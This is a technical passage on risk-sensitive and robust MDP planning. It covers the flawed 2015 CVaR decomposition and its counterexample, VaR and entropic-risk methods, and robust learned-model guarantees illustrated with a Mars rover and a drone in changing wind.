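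A planner that replaced the expected value in the equation with the CVaR would compare 55 minutes for the short route with 20 for the long one, so it would choose the long route in both cases.

### A risk level that changes along the way

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) adds a running risk level y to the state. y starts at α and then gives the fraction of runs from the current point that belong to the worst α of all runs. After a delay at the bridge, every run is in the worst tenth, so y rises to 1, at which the CVaR equals the mean. After an on-time crossing, only 5 of every 95 runs are in the worst tenth, so y falls to about 0.053.

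The method builds on a result by Pflug and Pichler, who used the dual form of the CVaR to split it across time steps. An imagined adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a weight ξ(x′) between 0 and 1/y, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. The risk level then becomes yξ(x′). Without discounting, the equation is

V(x, y) = min over a of { c(x, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) }

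At the bridge, the adversary uses a weight of 10 to raise the chance of a delay from 5% to 50%. The risk level after a delay is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the equation correctly gives 0.5 × 114.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 67.25 minutes.

The method is practical because y lies between 0 and 1 however large the costs are, so a small grid of levels covers it. Chow and colleagues used 21 levels for each of the 3,312 states of a simulated terrain map with 80 obstacles, and the calculation took about two hours. To imitate mapping errors, they shifted obstacles at random and ran each policy 20 times on each of 20 altered maps. The policy that minimized mean cost failed in more than 120 of the 400 runs, while the policy for α = 0.11 failed in five and had an only slightly higher average cost on successful runs (18.9 against 18.1).

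They also stated as theorems that the equation yields the optimal policy and that the error from the grid goes to zero as the levels get closer together. A single calculation would then give the best policy for every α.

### The counterexample

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that these optimality claims are false. One of their examples has two equally likely starting states, and only one of them offers a choice. The original is abstract and uses payoffs. Subtracting each payoff from 600 turns it into a problem about costs, which might describe a robot that finds its road either clear or blocked. A clear road costs 400. On a blocked road, the robot has three options:

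| Action on a blocked road | Cost | True CVaR of the whole run at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,200 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 600 |
| Detour | 600 for certain | 600 |
| Compromise | 700 or 200 with equal probability | 550 |

(The costs given here for the gamble reproduce all the values that Hau and colleagues report.)

With the compromise, the worse half of runs consists of the 25% that cost 700 and another 25% that cost 400, for an average of 550. With the gamble, it consists of 12.5% at 1,200 and 37.5% at 400, for an average of 600. The compromise is therefore the best action.

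The 2015 equation never selects it. Let w be the probability that the adversary gives to a blocked road. The true probability and α are both 0.5, so the risk level on the blocked road is 0.5 × (w/0.5), which equals w. For each action, the cost of the run under the adversary is w times the action's CVaR at level w, plus (1 − w) × 400:

| w | Gamble | Detour | Compromise | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
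| 0.25 | 600 | 450 | 475 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 550 | 500 |
| 1 | 300 | 600 | 450 | 300 |
| Highest over all w | 600 | 600 | 550 | 500 |

A real robot must choose one action for the blocked road, and that action's CVaR is the highest value in its column. The lowest of these CVaRs is 550. The equation reverses the order by finding the action with the lowest value for each w before the adversary chooses w, which gives 500. No policy achieves this value, because the robot would have to gamble when w is 1 and take the detour when w is 0.25, but it sees only a blocked road, and w exists only in the calculation.

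The equation gives w = 0.5, where the gamble and the detour tie at 500. Whichever the planner picks, the true CVaR is 600. In the original payoffs, the method computes a CVaR return of 100 and selects actions whose true value is 0, while the best action would have given 50.

A finer grid does not help, because the calculation above uses no grid. Raising the stakes of the gamble can make the loss from the wrong choice arbitrarily large. The error also extends to later work that relied on the equation, including a motion planner for automated cars among human drivers. Hau and colleagues suspect the error went unnoticed because the equation is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, where there is no choice of action to put in the wrong order. The bridge example shows that the equation can also give the right answer when there is a choice.

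Ni and Lai proposed a similar equation for the EVaR in 2022, but Hau and colleagues found that it fails even for a fixed policy. For a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.75, the equation gives 0.67, which is the CVaR, while the EVaR is 0.86. Hau and colleagues derived a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy, but using it to optimise a policy causes the same problem as with the CVaR.

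### The gap between the computed and the true CVaR

Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* when the value computed for a policy differs from its true CVaR. In the example, the equation produces a policy that takes the detour when y is at most 0.5 and gambles when y is higher. The computed worst case leaves y at 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. The true worst half of its runs is then every run with a blocked road. To represent that half, the adversary must raise the probability of a blocked road to 1, which also raises y to 1. But the policy gambles at y = 1, so the calculation never evaluates the detour under the weights that give it the worst value.

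They prove that, in terms of cost, the computed value never exceeds the true CVaR, so any error understates the risk. The two are equal exactly when the risk levels implied by the worst runs lead the policy to the actions taken in those runs. This holds for all policies that ignore y and for some that use it. For example, a policy that takes the compromise when y is at least 0.5 and the detour otherwise has a computed and a true CVaR of 550. A search that minimises the computed value still rejects this policy, because another policy has a computed value of 500.

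A single policy based only on the state and the running risk level also cannot be optimal for every α. In the same example, the best action on a blocked road is the detour at α = 0.25, the compromise at α = 0.5 and the gamble at α = 0.75. The running risk level there is 0.5 in all three cases, so the policy cannot choose a different action for each. Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each α. They still see value in the bounded risk level and leave open whether a corrected method for a single α could use it.

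Engineers who already have a policy from the 2015 method can keep it, but they should ignore the computed CVaR and estimate the true CVaR from new runs. The failure counts from the terrain map remain valid because they came from running the policies, but they do not show that the cautious policy had the lowest possible CVaR. The 400 runs also used only 20 altered maps, so they are not 400 independent tests of mapping errors.

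### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

In *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott (2011) avoid the problem by using the minimisation formula for the CVaR, in which s is a trial threshold. For a fixed s, the planner only has to minimise the expected overshoot, E[max(Z − s, 0)]. This is an ordinary average, so dynamic programming works as long as the state includes the cost so far. The planner then repeats the calculation for other values of s and keeps the best result.

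In the road example with s = 400, the expected overshoot on a blocked road is 200 for the gamble, 200 for the detour and 150 for the compromise, and there is no overshoot on a clear road. The compromise has the smallest overshoot, so the total is 400 + (0.5 × 150)/0.5 = 550, the correct answer. Thresholds of 300 and 500 both give 600. The best total over all policies is not convex in s, even though each policy's total is, so the planner should try the whole range of s. In this example, the best total stays at 600 for every s between 500 and 600, where a search that only moves downhill could get stuck.

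Tracking the risk level or the accumulated cost requires a larger table. On the terrain map, 21 risk levels require about 70,000 entries. If moves cost 1 each without discounting and a run can last 200 moves, tracking the accumulated cost requires about 666,000. The table can grow much faster when the costs are less regular. For example, twenty optional costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can add up to more than a million different totals.

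Some problems avoid this growth. In the road example, the cost depends only on the final state, so the planner doesn't need to track accumulated cost. The best threshold is always one of the six possible costs, so the planner can solve one ordinary planning problem for each. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study two kinds of objective in model checking, the automated verification of a model against a specification. Reachability objectives concern which target states a run reaches, and mean payoff is the long-run average per step, which no finite part of a run affects. They derive upper and lower bounds on the computational complexity of deciding whether a policy can meet a CVaR limit, alone or together with limits on the mean and the VaR. They also characterise how much memory and randomness such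 policies need.

When there are several limits, a robot may need to choose at random to meet them all. Suppose its cost must have a mean of at most 390 and a CVaR of at most 580. The gamble has a mean of 350 but a CVaR of 600, and the compromise has a CVaR of 550 but a mean of 425, so each breaks one limit. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between them meets both limits, with a mean of 387.5 and a CVaR of 575.

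The problem can be much harder when accumulated costs can be negative as well as positive. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) relates optimising the CVaR of such costs to the Skolem problem, a question about number sequences for which no algorithm was known at the time.

### Planning for value-at-risk

Hau and colleagues prove that the running risk level does work for the VaR. With the CVaR, an adversary distributes the weight over the next states while the planner chooses the actions, and the order of these steps matters. With the VaR, the planner both chooses the actions and divides the permitted probability α of exceeding the limit among the next states. Both steps are minimisations, so their order does not affect the result.

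*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) proposes a more direct, two-level method. The inner level finds the policy with the lowest probability of exceeding a target cost, and the outer level adjusts the target. To minimise the VaR, the procedure starts from any policy, calculates its VaR and checks whether some policy exceeds the next lower possible cost with probability at most α. If so, it adopts that policy and repeats the check. Otherwise, the current policy is optimal.

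On the bridge trip, a robot that always takes the long route has a VaR of 20 minutes at α = 0.1. The next lower possible trip time is 10 minutes. If the robot takes the short route when it is on time, the trip exceeds 10 minutes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, just under the limit of 0.1, so the procedure switches to this policy and stops with a VaR of 10 minutes. The answer is correct for VaR, but the new policy has a CVaR of at least 105 minutes, compared with 67.25 minutes for the policy with the lowest CVaR.

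For the total cost over a fixed number of steps, the inner level needs a larger state that includes how much of the target remains. Xia and Pan show that for the long-run VaR of the cost per step, the inner level reduces to an ordinary average-cost problem with the original state.

### Exponential utility

The exponential measure (1/z) ln E[exp(zZ)], also called the entropic risk measure, needs no extra state variable. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the cost so far multiplies the value of every option by the same positive factor and cannot change their order. For z > 0, the planner can minimise the expected exponential W(x) step by step:

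W(x) = min over a of { exp(z c(x, a)) Σ P(x′ | x, a) W(x′) }

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier proofs that no other risk measure has such a recursion, and *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) repeats the result. The result covers measures that depend only on the distribution of the total cost, and recursions that use only the original states. The mean and the worst case are included as the limits when z goes to zero and to infinity.

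On the bridge trip, the same property prevents the exponential measure from producing the policy with the lowest CVaR, which takes the short route only after a delay. The measure leads to the long route when z is above about 0.0175 per minute and to the short route when z is below that, whether or not the bridge has delayed the robot. The closest policy it can produce takes the long route in both cases and has a CVaR of 70 minutes instead of 67.25.

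Choosing z is also hard. Marthe and colleagues avoid the choice by computing the best policies for all values of z. They prove that there are finitely many such policies, each optimal over whole intervals of z, so the algorithm can skip many intermediate values. The engineer then calculates each policy's CVaR and picks the policy with the best one. In the road example this finds the right answer, because the compromise is optimal for z between about 0.0012 and 0.0066.

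The paper's main test models a shop that can stock up to 10 items and orders new ones over 10 periods. The algorithm found 20 policies. In the worst tenth of runs, the best of them averaged 35.56 in profit, compared with 34.68 for the policy with the highest mean profit.

The best of the 20 policies, all of which ignore past profit, earned less than a quarter of the highest achievable mean profit about once in 79,000 runs. A policy that also took accumulated profit into account did so about once in 1.6 million runs. Marthe and colleagues attribute the large gap to profit varying in every period, which makes the total so far very informative. They report that the gap can become insignificant in problems where rewards are rare and tied to reaching a goal.

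### Static and nested risk

The remaining option is to change the objective from static CVaR, used so far, to nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step. The first equation of this section then holds with CVaR in place of the expected value.

Static and nested CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose α = 0.1 and a robot incurs a loss of 100 only if two independent events, each with probability 0.1, both occur. The loss has probability 0.01, so it occurs in a tenth of the worst 10% of runs, and the static CVaR is 10. The nested CVaR is calculated backwards, starting after the first event. At that point the loss has probability 0.1, which fills the whole worst 10% of outcomes, so the CVaR is 100. The robot has a 0.1 probability of reaching that point, so the nested CVaR at the start is also 100. If the loss required five such events, the static CVaR would be 0.01, but the nested CVaR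 would still be 100.

Chow and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the adversary's budget. In static CVaR, the adversary has one budget for the whole run and can multiply the probability of any sequence of events by at most 1/α. In nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new budget at every step. With α = 0.1 and two steps, the static adversary can raise a probability of 0.01 to 0.1, while the nested one can raise it to 1.

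Supporters of nested measures value time consistency. Under a time-consistent risk measure, a plan that will rank at least as high as another at a later stage, whatever happens in between, also ranks at least as high now. Static CVaR violates this on the bridge trip. At the junction, the long route has the lower CVaR of remaining time whether or not there was a delay. Before the trip, however, the best plan is to take the short route after a delay. An operator who recalculated the CVaR at the junction would abandon that plan. *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (Ruszczyński, 2010) develops nested measures for MDPs from the requirement of time consistency. In robotics, *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning* (2021) uses nested CVaR and EVaR to plan routes for a rover.

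Supporters of static measures object that the nested value does not measure what most users want to know. An average over the worst tenth of missions has a clear meaning, and engineers can estimate it from test runs. A nested CVaR depends on how the run is divided into steps as well as on the distribution of the total cost. Marthe and colleagues consider it hard to interpret and usually a poor approximation. In their shop example, the nested policy earned 33.80 in the worst tenth of runs, less than the policy that ignored risk. Similarly, in the road example at α = 0.5, the nested CVaR is 600 for the gamble and the detour but 700 for the compromise, so a nested planner ranks the best action last.

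Pavone has worked in both camps, having co-authored the 2015 static method and studied time-consistent risk measures for predictive control. The exponential measure satisfies both camps on these points because it is time-consistent and depends only on the distribution of the total cost, but it is not coherent.

A robot can optimise static CVaR without changing its plan partway through a run. In the method of Bäuerle and Ott, the operator fixes the threshold s before the run and the robot minimises the expected overshoot above s, which is a time-consistent objective. On the bridge trip the threshold is 20 minutes. After a delay the robot has already exceeded it, so every further minute counts equally and the short route is better. Recalculating at the junction with the same threshold gives the same plan. The plan changes only if the operator ignores the delay and recalculates CVaR over the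 worst tenth of outcomes from the junction onward.

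## A rover with unreliable radio links: robust policies from learned models

The planning methods so far assume that the model's probabilities, such as the drawbridge's 5% chance of a delay, are known. In practice, engineers have to estimate them from data, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly if the estimates are wrong. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) addresses this problem and illustrates it with a simulated Mars rover.

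The rover crosses a grid to reach a target. At each step it either moves or tries to send a message over one of two unreliable radio channels, and the mission fails if it moves too many times without getting a message through. In the simplest version, a message gets through with probability v₁a + v₂b, where a and b are the reliabilities of two satellite links. The engineer knows the coefficients v₁ and v₂ for every position, but not a and b, which stay fixed. The model is therefore a parametric MDP, in which the probabilities are functions of unknown quantities. Each pair (a, b) defines one environment, and the rover operates in only one of them.

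### From counts to intervals

The standard approach ignores a and b and learns each transition probability separately. For every state and action, the engineer counts how often the rover tried the action and how often each outcome followed. The Clopper–Pearson method turns these counts into a confidence interval for each probability. For an error rate of 5%, the interval contains every probability under which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low each have a chance of at least 2.5%. If 400 of 1,000 messages got through, the interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.43. For an action that the rover never tried, it runs from 0 to 1.

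The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once, so the engineer divides the permitted error among them. The rover model with a 50 × 50 grid has about a million transitions. With an overall error of 0.1%, each transition is allowed an error of about one in a billion, and the interval for 400 successes in 1,000 tries widens to between 0.31 and 0.50, only three times as wide as before. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the error only among transitions that are not certain to happen, so each gets a larger share.

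The intervals form an interval MDP, in which each probability is known only to lie between two bounds. With 99.9% confidence, the true MDP lies within these bounds. This confidence level applies to all policies at once, so the engineer can compare any number of them on the same data and pick the best without the correction that the 459 separately tested controllers needed.

The intervals require a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most existing methods break this condition. These methods collect data, calculate intervals, and collect more data if the resulting bounds are too wide, using the full allowed error probability again in every round. With unlimited sampling, common types of interval will eventually exclude the true value,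 so a stopping rule that depends on the data can return a wrong interval every time. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

Schnitzer and colleagues assume a fixed set of independent samples when they prove their guarantee. This assumption is doubtful in one of their two experiments, where earlier results determine which actions the rover tries next.

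### Planning for the worst probabilities

Robust value iteration finds the policy with the best worst case in an interval MDP. It adds an imagined adversary to ordinary dynamic programming:

V(x) = min over actions a of { c(x, a) + max over P in 𝒫(x, a) of Σ P(x′) V(x′) }

Here 𝒫(x, a) is the set of all probability distributions over next states x′ that fit within the intervals for state x and action a. The planner starts with a rough guess for V and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. If the only penalty is 1 for a failed mission, V(x) is the worst-case probability of failure from x.

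The inner maximisation is easy to compute. Suppose an action can lead to the target, to a holding position from which the rover fails with probability 0.4, or to immediate failure. The intervals for the three outcomes are [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.2]. The adversary first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses 0.75 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcomes first, raising immediate failure to its upper bound of 0.2 and the holding position to 0.3. The worst-case probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32.

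*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, reports that engineers can run robust value iteration in two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm. With 99.9% confidence, the true cost of the resulting policy is no higher than the calculated worst case. This cost is still an average over random outcomes in the environment. A policy with a guaranteed success probability of 0.5 may fail in half of its missions.

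### Rectangularity

The equation assumes that the adversary can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. This assumption is called rectangularity because a rectangle likewise contains every combination of a value from one range with a value from another.

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because the adversary's choice of probabilities in one state never restricts its choice in another. The adversary can therefore work through the states one at a time, just as the planner does. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) shows that for a fixed policy the adversary's problem is itself an MDP, with the permitted probabilities as its actions.

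The same freedom makes the answer pessimistic. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, compare it to a coin whose bias can change with the memory of the person tossing it. An example from Grand-Clément, adapted here to the rover, shows how extreme the pessimism can be. Suppose exactly one of two links works, always the same one, but nobody knows which. A rectangular planner assumes that whichever link the rover uses is dead, so it concludes that no message will ever get through. But a rover that tries one link and remembers the result can send every message after the first attempt.

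When the environment is fixed, the best policy may need memory, as in this example, where the rover can learn from early results which environment it is in. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action. The adversary must then leave one of the example's links working, so a rover without memory can get half of its messages through by tossing a coin to choose a link. Dynamic programming still works under this condition, but the condition does not help when distant positions depend on the same links.

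Without any rectangularity assumption, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. Even calculating the worst case of a single fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip on a map can visit every town exactly once.

The proof turns the map into a model with one state per town and no choice of action for the robot. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, so it cannot choose them for each town independently. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the starting town, and a discount factor β below 1 reduces later rewards. The adversary tries to keep the total reward low by delaying each return to the starting town.

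The condition on incoming roads limits the average return time to n steps. For a given average, variation in the return time can only increase the discounted earnings. The total is therefore at least 1/(1 − βⁿ), with equality only if the robot always returns after exactly n steps. The adversary can arrange this if and only if there is a round trip that visits every town once. A fast method for finding the worst case would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

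Finding the best policy is also NP-hard in general, and according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst-case cost of a policy is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a hard case closer to the rover, in which several linear constraints limit a set of shared parameters. The difficulty depends on the number of parameters. Junges and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for a fixed policy and a fixed number of parameters, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the probability of reaching a target satisfies a given bound.

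### Projecting the intervals onto the links

Parameter tying is a simple way to use the shared links. It pools the counts of all transitions with the same formula. If 50 positions have a success probability of 0.5a + 0.5b and the rover made 20 attempts at each, the engineer can treat them as 1,000 attempts at one position. Tying also divides the permitted error among fewer intervals, because the rover model with a 50 × 50 grid has a million transitions but only 643 distinct formulas. However, tying can't use those 1,000 attempts for a position with the formula 0.51a + 0.49b, even though its success probability must be almost the same.

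Schnitzer and colleagues remove this limitation by projecting all the intervals onto the parameters. Each interval restricts the pair (a, b) to a band between two parallel lines, and the true pair lies in every band if all the intervals are correct. The overlap of the bands is a set U that contains the true pair with the original 99.9% confidence.

Suppose the data show that 0.5a + 0.5b lies in [0.6, 0.7] and 0.9a + 0.1b lies in [0.8, 0.9]. The rover has never visited a third position, where the success probability is 0.1a + 0.9b. This formula is twice the first minus the second:

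2(0.5a + 0.5b) − (0.9a + 0.1b) = 0.1a + 0.9b

The lowest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, at a = 0.975, b = 0.225, and the highest is 2 × 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6, at a = 0.825, b = 0.575. Both points are among the four corners of U. Without projection, the interval for this position would be [0, 1].

Planning directly with U is hard because U is not rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues replace it with larger sets that are. Enlarging the set cannot improve the worst case, so the guarantee remains valid. The tightest of these relaxations lets the adversary choose a different point in U for each state and action. Suppose the rover must send one message over the first link alone and then one over the second link alone, with a single attempt at each. If the adversary must use the same pair (a, b) both times, the success probability is at least 0.975 × 0.225 = 0.219. If it can change the pair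 between messages, the guarantee falls to 0.825 × 0.225 = 0.186. Without projection, the guarantee would be 0, because the rover has never tried either link alone.

This relaxation requires solving a small optimisation problem for every state and action in every round of value iteration. A relaxation that needs less computation calculates each formula's minimum and maximum over U once and uses them as the intervals of a new interval MDP. The two relaxations can give different answers only when an action has three or more outcomes, because with two outcomes the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

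Calculating only the ranges of the parameters, here [0.825, 0.975] for a and [0.225, 0.575] for b, takes even less computation but discards the relation between them. With these ranges, 0.5a + 0.5b could lie between 0.525 and 0.775, although the data had already narrowed it to between 0.6 and 0.7. The engineer can keep whichever bounds are tighter, but the projection then adds less.

Some models multiply parameters, so the boundaries of U are curved. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and enclose all its possible values with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope. Tighter parameter ranges give tighter envelopes, which can narrow the ranges further, so the method repeats these two steps.

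### How much tighter the guarantees became

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six simulated problems. For each problem, they recorded 100,000 runs with random actions and calculated bounds on the performance of the policy that is optimal in the true model. The table compares the bounds from tying alone with those from the relaxation that calculates a new interval for each formula. All bounds have 99.9% confidence.

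| Problem | Quantity | Tying alone | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 50 × 50 grid | probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft avoiding another, 200 × 40 grid | probability of success | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Underwater glider, 106 × 99 grid | expected time to goal | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |
| Keeping a customer, 1,000 levels | expected cost | 39.1 to 45.4 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
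| Betting game, 150 rounds | expected final money | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Two betting games at once, 10 rounds | expected final total | 26.4 to 40.6 | 31.1 to 32.9 |

For the rover, tying alone guarantees only a success probability of at least 0, which is true of every policy. Projection raises the guarantee to 0.488 with the same data and increases the calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds. In practice nobody knows the truly optimal policy, but a planner that maximises the guaranteed success probability will find a policy whose guarantee is at least as high.

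The tightest relaxation gave slightly better bounds for the aircraft, 0.769 to 0.838, but took five times as long. For the rover, it exceeded the two-hour limit on all three grid sizes. The faster relaxation also ran out of time on the double betting game with 20 rounds, which has 185,209 different formulas.

The published results for a medium-sized glider grid contain an error. The bounds from tying alone start at 62.3, and their relative width implies a true value of about 68. The projected bounds, 58.8 to 59.1, lie entirely below that range. This is impossible if both used the same data, because projection can only narrow the range. The other results do not have this problem.

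In the second experiment, the system updated its model during data collection and used it to choose the next actions. Projection then reached the same guarantees with up to ten times fewer runs. However, the samples in this experiment depend on earlier results.

### Risk aversion and distrust of the model

Robust value iteration and nested risk share the same equation. By the dual form, applying a coherent risk measure at each step gives the adversary a separate set of distributions for each state and action, which is a rectangular worst case. Grand-Clément derives these sets for the CVaR and EVaR. The usual limits on the adversary, such as a factor of 1/α for the CVaR, still hold, but they now apply to the transition probabilities at every step.

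Suppose one engineer trusts an estimate that a link fails 5% of the time and plans with the nested CVaR at α = 0.5. Another is indifferent to risk but knows only that the failure rate is between 0 and 10%. If they treat every link this way, they solve the same equation and can use the same policy.

As the rover makes more attempts, the second engineer's intervals shrink and the resulting policy approaches the one with the lowest average cost. The first engineer's α stays the same, so that engineer's policy remains cautious however much data the rover collects. The learned intervals also vary by location, and they correspond to a nested risk measure that is strict where the rover has made few attempts and lenient where it has made many.

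The static CVaR of the total cost also corresponds to a worst case over a set of probabilities, but this set is not rectangular, because the adversary has a single budget for the whole run, which links the steps. This also explains why the static CVaR needs a larger state than the nested CVaR. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, identify further cases in which robust planning and minimising a coherent risk measure coincide, in models that allow continuous states and unbounded costs.

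### Wrong formulas and missing outcomes

Projection gets its extra precision from the formulas, so the guarantee depends on the formulas being correct. Suppose a hill blocks the second link at the position the rover never visited, and the true success probability there is 0.1. The original interval of [0, 1] includes this value, but the projected interval of [0.3, 0.6] does not. Collecting more data at the other two positions would not reveal the mistake. The six benchmarks could not reveal such a mistake either, because the simulator generated the data with the same formulas the method used.

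A visit to the third position might expose the error. If the interval there were [0.65, 0.75], no pair (a, b) would fit all three intervals, and U would be empty. When the formulas are correct, U is empty with probability at most 0.1%, so Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty set as evidence against the formulas. They recommend then going back to the original intervals, which is safe only if the engineer also undoes the pooling, because parameter tying relies on the same formulas.

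A smaller error may go undetected and even make the results look more precise. If the interval at the third position were [0.55, 0.65], U would not be empty but would be much smaller, and the range for the first position would shrink from [0.6, 0.7] to [0.675, 0.7]. An engineer should therefore be suspicious when a few new observations narrow U sharply.

The method also requires information about which outcomes are possible. Suppose the rover keeps trying a link until a message gets through. It will eventually succeed with probability 1 if the link has any chance of working, and with probability 0 if the link is dead. A thousand failed attempts can't distinguish a dead link from one that works once in a million attempts. Zero remains a valid lower bound on the probability of eventual success, but no amount of data is certain to bring the bounds close to the true value. Kueffner and colleagues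 therefore assume that the engineer knows either the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for each of them. If the minimum is 1%, the engineer can rule out an outcome with 95% confidence when it never occurs in 299 attempts. The calculated worst case covers only the states in the model, even with intervals of [0, 1], so it leaves out the rover getting stuck in sand if no state represents that.

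Finally, the guarantee applies only to the pair (a, b) that produced the data. If a satellite degrades or the rover moves to a site with different links, the engineer has to collect new data.

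## A drone in changing wind: one policy for many environments

The rover worked in a single environment, so all the data it collected described the place where it would be used. A delivery drone flies in weather that changes from day to day, and its operator needs a policy that also works in weather nobody has measured yet. Researchers often study this problem by simulating a drone that carries a load through a windy valley. Three successive methods give guarantees for this problem, and each requires the designer to know less about the weather than the one before.

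### The valley and its weather

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) models the valley as a three-dimensional grid with obstacles and a target zone. At each step the drone moves one cell north, south, east, west, up or down. The wind then pushes it one more cell with a probability that depends on the wind speed. The state consists of the drone's position, the current weather (sunny or stormy) and the general wind direction. The weather and the wind can change at random during the day.

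The probabilities in this model depend on 900 parameters, which describe how the weather affects the drone in each zone of the valley and how the weather tends to change. An environment is one setting of all 900 parameters. A storm can still arrive by chance within an environment, but its probability is fixed.

A parametric MDP becomes an uncertain parametric MDP when its parameters have a probability distribution, which here represents how often each kind of day occurs. The methods in this section work even when this distribution is unknown, because they require only independent samples from it, which a designer might take from historical weather records.

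### A success level for most environments

Let J(π, θ) be the probability that policy π brings the drone safely to the target in environment θ. The guarantee consists of a success level λ and a violation probability ε such that, for a freshly drawn θ,

P( J(π, θ) < λ ) ≤ ε

The drone's failure probability in an environment is 1 − J(π, θ). The guarantee ensures that the VaR of this probability across environments, at risk level ε, is at most 1 − λ. Each failure probability is an average over all the flights the drone could make in that environment, so the guarantee limits the VaR of an average.

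Policies A and B from the first section both fail in 5% of all runs, but their success levels differ. Policy A has a success level of 0.95, while policy B has a success level of 0 for any ε below 0.05, because all its failures occur in one environment out of twenty.

But the guarantee does little to limit how bad the worst flights within an environment can be. With λ = 0.71, the drone may fail in 29% of flights every day, in which case the worst tenth of its flights are all failures. Measuring performance by average flight time has the same problem. An average of 20 minutes is compatible with 99 flights of 14 minutes and one of 614 minutes.

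A designer who cares about that one flight can replace the average with the CVaR of the flights in each environment. The sampling arguments below still work because they use only one number per environment. The difficulty is then in computing or bounding the CVaR for each sampled environment.

### A good policy for each day

Badings and colleagues start with the easier question of how often a good policy exists at all. They sample environments, use a model checker to find the best policy for each, and count how many reach the required success level. From this count they calculate bounds on the probability that a good enough policy exists for a random day. For example, they might find with 90% confidence that such a policy exists on at least 80% of days.

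The calculation uses only one yes-or-no result per environment, so the number of samples does not have to grow with the number of states or parameters. In experiments by Badings and colleagues, several thousand samples gave tight bounds. An earlier version of the work, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019), used a drone model with 2,500 random parameters. Badings and colleagues report a technical error in that version and correct it.

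The guarantee assumes that the operator observes the weather parameters on the day and computes a new policy for them. This is reasonable for a planner with good forecasts and enough computing time, but the guarantee does not cover a drone that leaves the factory with one policy.

### One policy for every day

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, look for a single policy that the drone can use without knowing the parameters. They draw N = 200 environments and solve

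maximise λ over all policies π, subject to J(π, θᵢ) ≥ λ for i = 1, …, N

This is the scenario approach in its general form, with a whole policy to find as well as the level λ.

The bound in the first section depends on the number of unknowns, which is too large here. The drone's model has 7,642 states with six actions each, so a policy that may choose actions at random has more than 38,000 free probabilities. With 200 samples, the bound gives ε = 1, which guarantees nothing.

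Rickard and colleagues therefore use a newer theorem by Garatti and Campi, in which the bound on ε depends on the number of support samples, the samples whose removal would change the solution. The fewer there are, the smaller the bound. If 20 of the 200 sampled days determine the policy, the other 180 have no influence on it and serve almost as an independent test that the policy has passed.

To find the policy, they start with one that chooses every action with equal probability. They find the sampled environment where it does worst, adjust the action probabilities slightly to improve the result there, and repeat with ever smaller adjustments. For comparison, they compute the best policy for each day separately, as Badings and colleagues do. They also compute a policy from an interval MDP, in which each transition probability can range from its lowest to its highest sampled value. The table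 shows the results, with 99.999% confidence, when all weather conditions are equally likely.

| Method | Success level λ | Bound on ε | Measured share of new environments below λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each day | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| The same, with the policy of another day | 0.301 | none | 0.749 |
| One policy from the interval MDP | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 |
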